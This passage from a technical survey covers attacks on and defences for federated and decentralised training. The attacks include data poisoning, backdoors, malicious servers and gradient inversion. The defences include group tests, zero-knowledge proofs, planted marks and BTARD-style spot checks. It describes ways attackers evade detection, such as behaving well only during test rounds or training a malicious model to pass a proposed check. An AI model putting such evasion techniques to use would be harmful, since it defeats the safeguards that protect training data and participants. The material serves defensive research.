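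The experimenters also tested an attack that shifts every label by one. On CIFAR-10, RFA did about as well as FedGT against this attack, and better when there were five attackers. MultiKrum did badly against the attack on the horse class, even though the experimenters gave it the true number of attackers. In a larger test, they put 30 clients, six of them attackers, into 12 groups of six. When the attack targeted one class, the threshold rule came close to the result achieved when the attackers were known.

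### When the tests run

FedGT ran its group test only once per training run, in round 1 for handwritten digits and in round 5 for CIFAR-10 and the skin images. By round 5, four rounds of bad updates had already entered the model. The attack's success dropped quickly after the test, but any attacker that the test missed could stay until the end of training.

The test round needs about twice the communication of an ordinary round of secure aggregation, because the 15 clients fill 32 places in the groups. Over 30 rounds, one test adds about 3 per cent to the total communication. RFA needs three times the ordinary communication in every round. A private version of MultiKrum also must run in every round, and each client's communication grows with the number of clients.

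Testing more often, say in every tenth round, would reduce the delay and add only about 10 per cent to communication. An attacker who started just after a test would get nine bad updates into the model before the next one. This assumes that the attacker also misbehaves during the test. Xhemrishi and colleagues mainly consider clients whose data was corrupted before training began, which they regard as the realistic threat among established organisations. A client that controls its own updates would notice a test round, because it has to send a masked update to each of its groups, and it could behave well until the test was over.

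*SMTFL* (2025) scores clients in groups of three and can split up a suspicious group in later rounds to find the attacker. If one attacker sends bad updates every round, the second grouping can be enough to identify it. An attacker that alternates between good and bad updates would take longer to find.

### What smaller groups reveal

With groups of one, FedGT is the same as ordinary federated learning, and the server sees each client's update. If all clients are in one group, it becomes full secure aggregation and the server cannot locate attackers. Between these extremes, smaller groups make attackers easier to locate because a larger share of the groups contain no attacker. If five of 15 clients are malicious, the chance that a random group contains no attacker is 43 per cent for a group of two, 15 per cent for a group of four and below 1 per cent for a group of eight. But a client's update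 is also easier to reconstruct from a sum of two updates than from a sum of eight.

The server can add and subtract the sums of overlapping groups, so privacy depends on more than group size. In the six-client example, adding groups 1 and 2 and subtracting groups 3 and 4 leaves 2A − 2F, which involves only two clients' updates even though each group has three members. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation with r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients that any such combination can involve (2 in this example). They chose their own groups so that r equals the group size, which is 4 in the 15-client design and 6 in the 30-client design.

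The proof covers only the group sums, and the server may learn more when it removes an attacker. In the example, the server can add the four group sums and halve the result to get the sum of all six updates. If it excludes D and also collects the sum of the other five updates from the same round, it can subtract that from the sum of all six to get D's update exactly. This leak is serious if D is an honest client that the test wrongly flagged. The server can avoid it by using all six updates in the current round and excluding D from the next, but this lets one more bad update into the model.

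### Proving that a hidden update is small

The alternative is to keep every update hidden and have each client prove that its own update meets some condition. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) has each client commit to its update by sending it in a locked form that the client cannot change later. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update stays within a size limit. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and knows who sent it.

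RoFL can limit either the change to each parameter or the length of the whole update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, prove a limit on length with a fact from number theory: every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. To show that an update x is no longer than B, the client finds whole numbers that satisfy

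B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

and proves that the equation holds without revealing x. For an update (3, 4) and a limit of 6, the squares have to add up to 36 − 25 = 11, and 9 + 1 + 1 + 0 works. For (5, 6) they would have to add up to 36 − 61 = −25, which is impossible. Because the arithmetic wraps around at a large number, the client must also prove that its values are too small for this to happen.

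These proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer. For an update with 262,000 parameters and a limit on each parameter, Lycklama and colleagues measured 154 seconds of client computation on a machine with 16 virtual processors, and 477 seconds on one with two. The server needed about 19 seconds per client to check the proof. The upload grew from about 1 MB to 51 MB, or to 75 MB with a limit on the update's total length. If the 51 MB upload grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a billion parameters would need an upload of about 195 GB per client in every round.

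The server can save time by checking only a random sample of the parameters, chosen after the clients have committed to their updates. This cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9 and the server's from 19 to 3, but saved almost no bandwidth. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of the parameters. A sample of about 3,700 parameters would then have a one in 100 million chance of missing it. An update that broke the limit in only ten parameters would pass about 87 per cent of the time, although the researchers consider such an attack very hard to carry out. With sampling, a round of training took 131 seconds for an image model, compared with 21 seconds for secure aggregation alone. For a larger text model, which takes longer to train, a round took 1,114 seconds instead of 881.

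The server can also start the next round while it checks the proofs from the last one. If a proof fails, the server stops the new round and restores the earlier model, so it detects the attack one round late. It does not unmask the new updates until the check is finished, because an attacker might have altered the model to make honest clients' updates leak more information.

### Clients that disrupt the protocol

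An attacker can also spoil the sum by sending inconsistent masks. RoFL detects this, but has to abandon the round and try again with other clients. One version of ACORN, another system with size proofs, also has to stop. Ma and colleagues compare the systems that can finish the round anyway:

- EIFFeL removes bad updates in every round and supports many kinds of check besides size limits. However, each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so doubling the number of clients quadruples it.
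- ACORN-robust is much cheaper per client, but needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages between the server and 1,000 clients for a single sum.
- Armadillo needs three exchanges, however many clients there are. Its clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as ACORN-robust's, but it computes a sum up to 8.9 times faster, because the server spends less time waiting for replies. Its test settings allowed for at most 5 per cent malicious clients.

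### Attacks that stay within the limit

A limit on update size works well against an attacker who can attack in only one round. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for a digit model or 100 for a picture model. A size limit stopped this attack even when the attacker knew about the limit and adapted to it. A limit of 1.5 times the median update size also stopped a single client from making the model misread common pictures, even when the client attacked in every round.

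But a size limit has the same weakness as CustodianFL's distance check. An attacker can reverse an honest update without changing its length and still produce a valid proof. A free rider who sends zeros always passes, and a client that trains normally on mislabelled data can pass too. With enough attackers, an attack can work even on common pictures. The attack on the digit model succeeded more than half the time when about 27 per cent of the clients in each round were malicious.

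A limit also fails against a patient attacker who targets rare examples. One client that took part in every round taught the digit model to read European-style sevens as ones, with 50 per cent success after 75 rounds. The attack took 500 rounds to reach the same level with Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. Honest clients have few such pictures, so their updates do little to correct the model. An attacker can also use common pictures by adding an artificial pattern that makes them rare enough. Every proof the attacker sends is valid, so the server never identifies it.

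Lycklama and colleagues consider this less worrying on phones, because a server that picks a few clients at random from hundreds of thousands will rarely pick the same attacker repeatedly. This reasoning does not apply to 15 hospitals that all take part in every round. Group tests are practical at that scale, but they cannot easily replace size limits on phones. FedGT's decoder has to consider every possible pattern of test results, and the number of patterns grows from 256 with eight groups to more than a trillion with 40.

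## Clients checking the server

Group tests and size proofs protect the server from its clients, but not the reverse. The server chooses which model each client receives and can send different models to different clients. A dishonest server can use this to make a client's model memorise the client's data, or to make the client's next update reveal that data directly.

### Returning a client's own model

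*Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2025) studies an attack called targeted overfitting. The server sends most clients the average of all the updates, but sends its target a model built only from the target's own update, or from the updates of a few targets. Over several rounds, the target's model fits its own training data too closely. An attacker can then tell more easily whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in that data. The paper measures this as the chance that the attacker ranks a record from the training data above one that wasn't in it, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance rose from 0.75 to 0.97 on images of tissue and from 0.51 to 0.70 on handwritten digits.

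A client could compare the model it sent with the one it got back, since the two are identical if the server simply returns the client's model. But many servers apply the average through an optimiser such as Adam, which carries over momentum from earlier rounds, so the two models differ even when the server cheats. The client therefore marks its own contribution. An honest average dilutes the mark with other clients' work, so a mark that comes back at nearly full strength suggests that their work is missing. El Mestari and colleagues tried three kinds of mark:

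- **Label flipping.** The client takes some examples from its rarest class, gives them a wrong label and trains on them. It then subtracts the returned model's accuracy on these examples from its own model's accuracy. If its own model reproduces 18 of 20 wrong labels and an honest average reproduces 2, the difference is 0.8. If the server returns the client's own model, the difference is 0.
- **Trigger injection.** The client adds a small white patch to some images, gives them all the same label, and counts how often the returned model assigns that label to patched images. With ten classes and 50 test images, guessing would give about five hits, and ten or more would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. But an honest average may keep some of the mark, so the main comparison used a much higher threshold of 90 per cent.
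- **Fingerprinting.** The client adds a small secret vector s to its update g and sends g + αs. It then computes the inner product of s with the update that comes back. Other clients' updates are nearly unrelated to s, so with five equally weighted clients the fingerprint should return at about α/5. If the server uses only this client's update, it returns at about α.

### How quickly the marks work

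The main tests used five image datasets, with either one target among five clients or three targets among seven.

| Mark | Round of detection, one target | F1, one target | Round of detection, three targets | Best F1, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1 | 0.68–1.00 | 1, but 10 on tissue images | 0.72–0.94 |
| Trigger | 1–2 | 0.67–0.91 | 2–6 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Fingerprint | 1 | 0.80–1.00 | 8 on digits, none on the other four | not given |

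For one target, the abstract of *Poison to Detect* reports a more modest result, with detection within one to two rounds and F1 scores up to 0.7. That would be a poor score here, because the reported precision and recall imply that about half the test cases were attacks, and a client that always raised the alarm would then score 0.67. On CIFAR-10, for example, label flipping caught every attack but had a precision of only 51 per cent, so it also flagged nearly every honest case. However, a separate table of best results gives a perfect score for the same dataset at the same stated threshold, so it is unclear how well label flipping did there.

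Clients are harder to protect when several are targeted, because their fingerprints dilute one another. An attack on one of five clients makes the target's fingerprint five times as strong as it would be under honest averaging, but an attack on three of seven makes each target's fingerprint only 2.3 times as strong (1/3 against 1/7). A stronger fingerprint would be easier to detect, but El Mestari and colleagues found that it disrupted training.

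The effect of adding more clients is less clear. In theory, an honest average of 20 updates should dilute a mark more than an average of five, which would make a single target easier to protect. But in a test on handwritten digits with 20 clients, fingerprinting scored only about 0.50 for one target, which El Mestari and colleagues attribute to a poorly set threshold. Label flipping scored 0.84 when clients had very different data and 1.0 when their data was more alike. The researchers also report that the gap between targeted and other clients narrowed when the group grew from 20 to 50, with more false alarms when there were several targets.

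The marks have little effect on the shared model's accuracy if few clients use them. One marking client among 20 had no visible effect. When ten of the 20 each flipped the labels on 35 per cent of their rarest class, accuracy on tissue images fell by about 2 percentage points and did not recover. At most 1.9 per cent of all labels were wrong (0.5 × 0.35 / 9), because the rarest of nine classes holds at most a ninth of a client's data. Flipping only 10 per cent of that class caused no visible loss of accuracy. Label flipping also takes nearly twice as long to run as the trigger test, because the client has to measure accuracy before and after aggregation.

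Secure aggregation with cancelling masks prevents this particular attack, because the server cannot unmask one client's update alone.

### When a missing mark is the warning

A server may also leave out a client's update, perhaps to save work or to favour a competitor. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) uses a backdoor to detect this. In each round, one client whose identity the server does not know trains a backdoor into its update, triggered by a patch of 2 × 2 pixels, and scales the backdoor up so that it survives averaging. If the returned model does not respond to the patch, the server has probably dropped or altered the update. Later training soon erases the backdoor.

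The method works with secure aggregation and adds no communication. Qin and colleagues report that it has a 99.99 per cent chance of detection over 100 rounds of omission and is more than 1,000 times as fast as cryptographic proofs on ResNet-18, a common image network. But each client gets only one turn per cycle, so with 20 clients, a server that always drops the same one could go unnoticed for up to 19 rounds.

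Marks can also conflict with the server's defences, because a marked update looks like a poisoned one. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, tested this with 30 clients fine-tuning small language models. Some clients used watermarked text so they could later prove their data had contributed. When two clients did so, a server that filtered out unusual updates removed 96.5 per cent of their updates, and the watermark was no longer detectable. The filter raised the model's loss by at most 0.34 per cent across the tests. An honest server that filters updates this way could therefore set off Qin and colleagues' alarm. A server that wants to overfit a target cannot use such a filter as an excuse, because it needs the target's update.

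### Altered models that expose data

In gradient inversion, the server reconstructs training examples from a client's update. A passive server only reads the updates, so the client has nothing to detect. An active server first alters the model so that the update reveals more. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), which studies passive attacks, notes that active attacks extract data much more effectively but that clients may detect them by inspecting the model.

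The attacks often exploit fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the inputs. For a single training example, the gradient of a neuron's weights is the input multiplied by some number, and the gradient of its bias is that same number. If the input is (3, 5) and the number is 2, the gradients are (6, 10) and 2, and dividing the first by the second gives back (3, 5). A batch normally mixes the gradients of its examples together. To separate them, the server can give all neurons in a layer the same weights but different biases, so that they all measure brightness, for instance, but respond above different levels. If two images have brightness 15 and 25, a neuron that responds above 10 reacts to both, and one that responds above 20 reacts only to the brighter image. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only those of the darker image.

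A layer of identical neurons is an obvious sign of an attack, because normal training does not produce one. More recent attacks avoid such patterns by training the malicious model. SEER trains it together with a secret decoder, which picks out one image from a batch of hundreds. Geminio lets the server describe the target images in ordinary words, such as "human faces", and raises the model's loss on them so that they dominate the update.

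### Checking the model before training

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested SEER, Geminio and two attacks that set weights by hand. Before sending anything, the client runs three checks:

- **Weights.** The client looks for neurons that are nearly identical or multiples of one another, for weights that take only a few values, and for biases that are sorted or evenly spaced. Any of these raises the alarm.
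- **Loss.** The client compares the received model's loss on each of its examples with that of the model it trained in its last round. The alarm needs two of four signs: an extreme maximum, many examples with unusually high loss, a much higher 95th percentile, or a much wider relative spread.
- **Gradients.** The client compares the size of each example's gradient under the same two models. At the standard settings, the signs are a fall of more than half in the average size, a fall of more than 20 per cent in the spread, and an average below a tenth of its old value. The alarm needs two of them. This check mainly targets SEER, which suppresses gradients.

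The combined checks caught every attack in all 22 main test setups. With 100 clients, the false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent of honest rounds. With ten clients, it was 34 per cent in one setup, 24 per cent in another, 7 per cent in a third and close to zero in the rest. Most of the false alarms in the two worst setups came from the loss check. One likely reason is that a client's last model fits its own small dataset very well, so an honest average looks worse. More cautious thresholds reduced the false-alarm rate in those two setups to about 4 per cent and still caught nearly all the attacks.

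With 64 examples per batch, the three checks together took about 12 seconds on ResNet-18, 22 seconds on the deeper ResNet-34 and 32 seconds on a small network with large fully connected layers. On ResNet-18, the gradient check took 10.5 of the 12 seconds. Carletti and colleagues ran the checks on a data-centre GPU, so a phone would need much longer.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, propose a faster check that needs no older model. The client runs five trial training steps on 128 of its own examples and records the mean, spread and largest value of the weights and biases in the layers that attackers usually alter. It also records the outputs of up to three batch-normalisation layers, which SEER exploits. For each measurement x, it computes a Z-score,

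Z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier measurements. A very large Z-score raises the alarm. This took between 0.72 and 0.88 seconds on a consumer GPU.

There is much less evidence for this method. An honest model's scores stayed below 4,000, and one attack produced a score of nearly 100 billion. But Wang and Li give no detection or false-alarm rates, and their results cover only that attack, which an older check also detects. They do not report a score for SEER.

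They argue instead that SEER is impractical because it depends on batch normalisation, which many modern networks do not use, and because several local training steps overwrite the server's changes. They think an attack cannot be both powerful and hidden. But SEER's history is a reason for caution, because its designers proposed a check for batches in which one example's gradient outweighs all the others, then trained SEER to pass it. A future attacker could likewise train a malicious model to keep its loss and gradients close to those of earlier rounds. Carletti and colleagues recognise that attackers would need to do this, but did not test such an attack. Newer attacks, including those in *ARES* (2026) and *No More Guessing* (2026), also work without changing the network's structure. *No More Guessing* assumes that clients use the model they receive without verifying it, so it does not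 show that its attack could evade a check.

### Acting on an alarm

In Wang and Li's method, the client can withhold its update for the round and try again in the next. This stops gradient inversion, because the client has not yet sent anything the server could use. Carletti and colleagues also have the client notify the server, which helps if the model was corrupted by accident but warns a dishonest server that the client noticed.

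A planted mark can reveal an attack only after the client has sent at least one update. That delay is acceptable for targeted overfitting, where the harm builds up over many rounds, but a single update may be enough for a gradient inversion attack to recover images. El Mestari and colleagues leave the response to the client, which can quit the training run or warn others if it has a way to reach them. If clients can communicate, they could also compare hashes of the models they received. This would take very little computation or bandwidth and would reveal that the server had sent different versions, but it would not catch a server that sent the same altered model to everyone.

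After a false alarm, the client misses a round and the shared model goes without that client's data for the round. At a false-alarm rate of 34 per cent, a client would miss about a third of honest rounds. If it left permanently at the first alarm, even a rate of 4 per cent would give it a 56 per cent chance of leaving an honest run within 20 rounds, assuming the errors are independent. Clients with rare data are again at greater risk. El Mestari and colleagues point out that such a client's mark may survive an honest average because no other client has similar data to counteract it.

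Clients that rarely take part have an additional problem, because the last model they trained may be many rounds old. Carletti and colleagues tested this with 30 per cent of clients taking part in each round, an average gap of about three rounds. Clients taking part for the first time had no earlier model, so they used a randomly initialised one for comparison. The checks still separated attacks from honest rounds with an AUC between 0.989 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation.

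Phones may wait much longer than three rounds between turns. If a server picks 100 phones at a time from 100,000, each phone takes part about once in 1,000 rounds. Gradients often shrink as a model improves, so after such a gap an honest server's model could look like one whose gradients SEER has suppressed. The weight check and Wang and Li's trial steps avoid this problem because they do not use an old model. Planted marks are of little use to a phone that takes part this rarely, because hundreds of rounds of training will have erased the mark before the phone receives another model, whether or not the server was honest.

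## Recomputing a random sample of the work

When all participants can read the training data, one participant can check another's update by repeating the computation and comparing the results. This is more direct than looking for unusual updates, which can miss a false update that looks normal or flag an honest one that looks strange. Repeating all the work would double the computing, so a system can instead repeat a random sample and limit how much harm the unchecked work can do in the meantime.

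*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system of this kind called BTARD, short for Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce. It works without a central server or trusted participants, as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious. Each participant, called a peer, holds the whole model and updates it after every batch.

### One step of BTARD

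BTARD builds on all-reduce, a standard way to average gradients without a server. Each of the n peers takes charge of one part of the gradient. With 16 peers and a gradient of 1.6 million numbers, the first peer collects everyone's first 100,000 numbers, combines them and sends back the result. The second peer does the same for the next 100,000, and so on. A step runs as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of data. A public random seed determines the batch, so any other peer can work out which examples it contains.
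2. The peer splits its gradient into n parts, publishes a hash of each part, and sends each part to the peer in charge of it.
3. Each peer combines the parts it receives, publishes a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
4. The peers jointly draw a random number, which selects the validators and the peers they will check. It also sets the seeds for the next batches.
5. Each validator repeats one peer's gradient computation from the step just finished, instead of computing a new gradient of its own. The other peers carry on training.

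An attacker has to commit to the hash of a false gradient before it can know whether anyone will check that gradient. If it later claims to have sent a different gradient, the hash will not match.

No peer can steer the random draw. Each peer picks a random string of bits and publishes a hash of it. Once all the hashes are published, the peers reveal their strings and combine them with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. One honest peer is enough to make the result unpredictable. A peer that dislikes the result could force a new draw by refusing to reveal its string, so the others ban any peer that refuses.

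### CenteredClip

To combine the gradients, BTARD uses CenteredClip, a robust aggregation rule that Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its output x is the solution of

Σ (gᵢ − x) · min{1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖} = 0,

where gᵢ is the part of the gradient that peer i sent and τ is a chosen limit. Each gradient pulls the result towards itself. A distant gradient pulls harder than a near one, but never harder than τ, and the result settles where the pulls cancel out. To find this point, the peer in charge starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it by the average pull.

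In the earlier example with the values −36, 2 and 4, the plain average is −10. CenteredClip gives −2 with τ = 10, and 2, the same as the median, with τ = 1. Sending −36,000 instead of −36 would not change either CenteredClip result. The rule behaves like a median when τ is small and like an average when τ is very large.

Like other robust rules, CenteredClip limits the harm in each step but does not remove the attacker.

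### Checking the peers that combine the gradients

A peer in charge of one part could also return a false result. The others cannot simply repeat the calculation, because each of them would need everyone's gradients, or n times as much data. Instead, they use the shared random number to pick a random direction z. Each peer then publishes a single number for each part,

sᵢ = ⟨z, (gᵢ − x) · min{1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖}⟩,

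where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If x is correct, these numbers add up to zero.

Suppose three peers send (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), and τ is large enough that nothing is clipped. The correct result is the average, (2, 4). If z is (0.6, 0.8), the peers publish −2.2, −0.8 and 3.0, which add up to 0. If the peer in charge returns (1, 4) instead, they publish −1.6, −0.2 and 3.6, which add up to 1.8 and expose the false result. An error could go undetected only if it left a remainder exactly perpendicular to z. The peer in charge could not plan such an error, because it had to publish a hash of its result before it knew z.

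If a malicious peer returns a false result, its accomplices can still hide it by publishing false values of sᵢ that bring the total back to zero. The peer in charge holds the gradients and could detect the false values, but a malicious one won't report them. Validators therefore check the numbers that their targets published as well as the gradients. If more than half of the peers find that a result lies suspiciously far from their own gradients, a resource-intensive fallback begins, in which everyone checks how the peer in charge combined that part.

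### Accusing a peer

In the protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues, a validator that finds a mismatch publicly accuses its target. All peers then repeat the disputed computation and compare it with the published hashes. If the accusation is right, they ban the target, along with any peer that covered up for it. If it is wrong, they ban the accuser.

Each accusation interrupts everyone's work but removes at least one malicious peer, so seven attackers can cause at most seven interruptions. A malicious validator can approve false work without penalty, so only checks by honest validators help catch attackers.

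Some offences leave no public proof, such as sending one peer data that does not match its hash. The victim can have the attacker removed, but has to leave as well. A malicious peer can use the same procedure against an honest one, which slightly lowers the share of attackers. With 7 attackers among 16 peers, one such exchange leaves 6 among 14, lowering the share from 43.8 to 42.9 per cent. If all seven attackers did this, only two honest peers would remain. The model would be safe from the attackers, but the run would have lost most of its computing power.

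### Communication

In ordinary all-reduce, the data that each peer sends and receives grows with the number of parameters d but hardly depends on the number of peers n. BTARD adds the hashes and test numbers. Each peer publishes about n of these and receives everyone else's, so it handles about n² of them. The total data per peer is therefore O(d + n²).

With 64 peers, n² is only 4,096, negligible beside a gradient with millions of entries. With 10,000 peers it is 100 million, as large as the gradient of a model with 100 million parameters. The notation also leaves out constants, and a hash typically takes 32 bytes while a gradient entry takes four or fewer. The hashes for one step would therefore take about 131 KB with 64 peers but 3.2 GB with 10,000. At four bytes per entry, the full gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes 4 GB.

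The peers also have to wait for one another, which can take a long time over the internet. Gorbunov and colleagues reduced the number of waiting points to two per step by running the random draw and the checks in the background.

### How long an attacker lasts

In a run with 16 peers, 7 of them malicious, and two validators per step, a given attacker has a 2/16 chance of being checked at each step, and the chance that its validator is honest is about 9/16. The attacker therefore has a roughly 7 per cent chance of being caught by an honest validator at each step, so catching it takes about 14 steps on average. In general, with n peers, m validators per step and a malicious share δ, the average is about n / (m(1 − δ)) steps.

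This is an approximation, because it treats the validator as a random choice from all 16 peers. The validator must be one of the other 15, of whom 9 are honest, so the chance is 2/16 × 9/15 = 7.5 per cent and the average is 13.3 steps. Both figures assume that the membership stays the same, but each ban makes the remaining attackers easier to catch. The number of steps also varies widely by chance, and about 2 per cent of attackers would last more than 50.

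A validator can catch an attacker only in the steps where it cheats. An attacker that cheats in every tenth step therefore lasts about ten times as long as one that cheats in every step, but it still submits about 13 false gradients before a validator catches it. An attacker that cheats only once has a 92.5 per cent chance of going unnoticed. The system then depends on CenteredClip to keep that single false gradient from doing serious harm.

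The delay also grows with the size of the run unless the number of validators grows too. With 10,000 peers, the same share of attackers and still two validators, it would take an average of about 8,900 steps to catch a given attacker. Keeping that average at 14 steps would take 1,250 validators, or one eighth of the peers.

### How BTARD performed

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers. Seven peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. In some attacks, they reversed their gradients or all sent the same random direction, magnified 1,000 times in both cases. In others, they used flipped labels or sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old. Gorbunov and colleagues also tested two versions of an attack that sends the honest average with its sign reversed, and the LIE attack (called ALIE in this paper) from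 the section on screening client updates.

The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With strong clipping (τ = 1), one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except ALIE, which required two. ALIE works well against strong clipping for the same reason that it works against a median. Weak clipping (τ = 10) was more vulnerable to the magnified attacks. One validator was enough against every attack when only three peers were malicious or when the attackers struck every tenth step.

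Without an attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and weak clipping made almost no difference. The component-wise median, the geometric median and CenteredClip on a trusted server all failed against most of the attacks, and the component-wise median did not converge even without attackers. But none of these three methods bans anyone, so the attackers could continue for the whole run.

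When two of 16 peers act as validators, they take up one eighth of the computing power. The other 14 have to do all the training, so the same amount of work takes about 14 per cent longer.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on Wikipedia text. They used 16 cloud machines, 7 of them malicious, and one validator per step. The attackers reversed their gradients, flipped labels or sent a random direction, starting at step 1,000 or 5,000. Some attacks raised the model's loss sharply, but it recovered in much less time than retraining from the beginning to the same point would have taken. Without an attack, the loss with BTARD was at most 1.3 per cent higher than with ordinary training. A step took 28.6 seconds, so by the arithmetic above, a given attacker would last about 27 steps, or 13 minutes, in a run of two to three days.

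This test did not include ALIE, the one attack that had required a second validator. Gorbunov and colleagues left it out because the attackers would need to exchange gradients among themselves an extra time at every step, which is hard to do efficiently between real machines. This extra exchange would also make ALIE harder for real attackers, but not impossible.

CenteredClip took between 0.36 and 0.94 seconds on a CPU, depending on how many repetitions it needed, and less than 0.1 seconds on a GPU. Gorbunov and colleagues report an overhead of under 3 per cent of the step time without an attack and under 4 per cent during one. However, they attribute 4.6 of the 28.6 seconds to combining the gradients, which does not fit these timings.

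In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines were malicious and each step had four validators. The peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150. This was slower than the roughly 50 steps expected from a simple calculation that assumes four checks at every step. Gorbunov and colleagues ran each of the two attacks in this test only once.

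### Newcomers and returning attackers

In the basic version of BTARD, peers can be removed from the initial list but not added. An open run also has to admit newcomers, who may be Sybil identities or banned attackers returning under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest that a new peer compute gradients and publish their hashes at every step, while the other peers leave its work out of the model until validators have approved T of its gradients.

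Each extra identity therefore needs extra computing power. Suppose T is 10 and an attacker splits one GPU evenly between two identities. Each can do the correct work only half the time, so its chance of passing all ten checks is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. The attacker does better to use the whole GPU for honest work under one identity. With 16 peers and two validators, as above, that identity would take about 142 steps on average to pass ten checks. The attacker could then expect to submit about 13 false gradients before the next ban.

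Gorbunov and colleagues recommend a T large enough for the model to recover from an attack and make some progress before the attacker can return. Their convergence proofs do not cover this heuristic, which also requires attackers to hold less than half of the total computing power.

### Repeating all the work

BTARD needs several gradients for the same part of the model so that CenteredClip can limit the effect of a false one until a validator finds it. A single pipeline doesn't provide several gradients to compare, so Lu and colleagues repeat all the work, which removes the delay that comes from checking only a sample. They assume that the first and last stages are trustworthy, because the owner of the training data runs them. When they detect tampering at a stage, they skip that stage and continue the iteration instead of restarting it.

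Duplication would halve the throughput of a fixed group of machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed Sentinel to avoid this loss. Duplication also takes up extra GPU memory, as Lu, Dai and colleagues acknowledge in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the work.

In an open run, duplication also fails if one attacker controls both copies and makes them agree. If 7 of 16 machines are malicious, both machines in a randomly chosen pair would be malicious 17.5 per cent of the time. Adding a third copy would reduce the chance that all are malicious to about 6 per cent, but would cut throughput to a third of what it would be without duplication.

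### Finding the disputed operation

If two copies of a computation disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. In BTARD, all peers then repeat the computation. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same training task to two or more providers, called trainers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and checks only that one, so it can be far less powerful than the trainers' machines. Most of the Verde researchers work for Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training.

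In the first of the search's two phases, each trainer sends hashes of the saved copies (checkpoints) it made at regular intervals. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the trainers repeat the segment just before it with more closely spaced checkpoints. For example, with 8,000 steps and 20 checkpoints per level, the referee narrows the dispute to 400 steps, then to 20, then to a single step. Bisection, which halves the range each time, would take 13 exchanges. Arun and colleagues rejected it because 20 or even 100 hashes easily fit into one message.

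In the second phase, the trainers send hashes for every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first hash that differs. If one trainer used the wrong operation or the wrong input, the referee can tell from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. The referee has to repeat the operation itself only if the trainers agree on the inputs but report different outputs. Repeating that one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

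In the example, each trainer repeats 421 steps, or 5.3 per cent of the original work. Using 100 checkpoints per level reduces this to about 1 per cent, but increases the storage needed for a model with 8 billion parameters from several hundred gigabytes to several terabytes. Arun and colleagues do not report how long a complete dispute takes. If the original task took ten days, repeating 5.3 per cent of it would take almost 13 hours, and the dispute could begin only after the task was finished. Verde therefore works in close to real time only if the client divides training into short tasks. Hashing time also matters for short tasks, because one hash of the full training state of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds.

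### Making results match exactly

Verde and BTARD both compare hashes, and a hash changes completely if even one bit of the result changes. Honest machines do not always produce identical results, because computers round numbers after each operation and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. If a machine kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,010. In a run with mixed hardware, BTARD could ban an honest peer over such a difference. The ALBERT test avoided the problem by using the same type of GPU throughout.

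To solve this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. The fixed order prevents some of the parallel work that makes GPUs fast. The table shows how much longer RepOps takes to run than ordinary software. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the total computing for two trainers as a multiple of one ordinary run.

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps | Computing for two trainers |
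|---|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 258% | 7.2× |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 8.2× |
| Training Llama-1B | T4 | 374% | 9.5× |
| Training Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 3.3× |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 126% | 4.5× |

These overheads are far below those of a cryptographic proof. Arun and colleagues say a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, and about 15 minutes for a single training step of a model with 125 million parameters. But RepOps so far supports only one GPU per trainer and 32-bit numbers. Large models usually train on many GPUs with shorter numbers, which are faster to process, so the overhead compared with normal practice could be higher.

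Requiring exact arithmetic for spot checks also slows the whole run, because a peer does not know in advance which steps a validator will repeat and so has to use RepOps for all of them. At the A100 rate for Llama-1B, this would add 67 per cent to everyone's running time, while using two of 16 peers as validators would add 14 per cent. Together they would make the run take about 1.9 times as long, nearly as slow as full duplication on identical machines. A validator could accept small differences instead, but an attacker could then hide a change of that size in every step.

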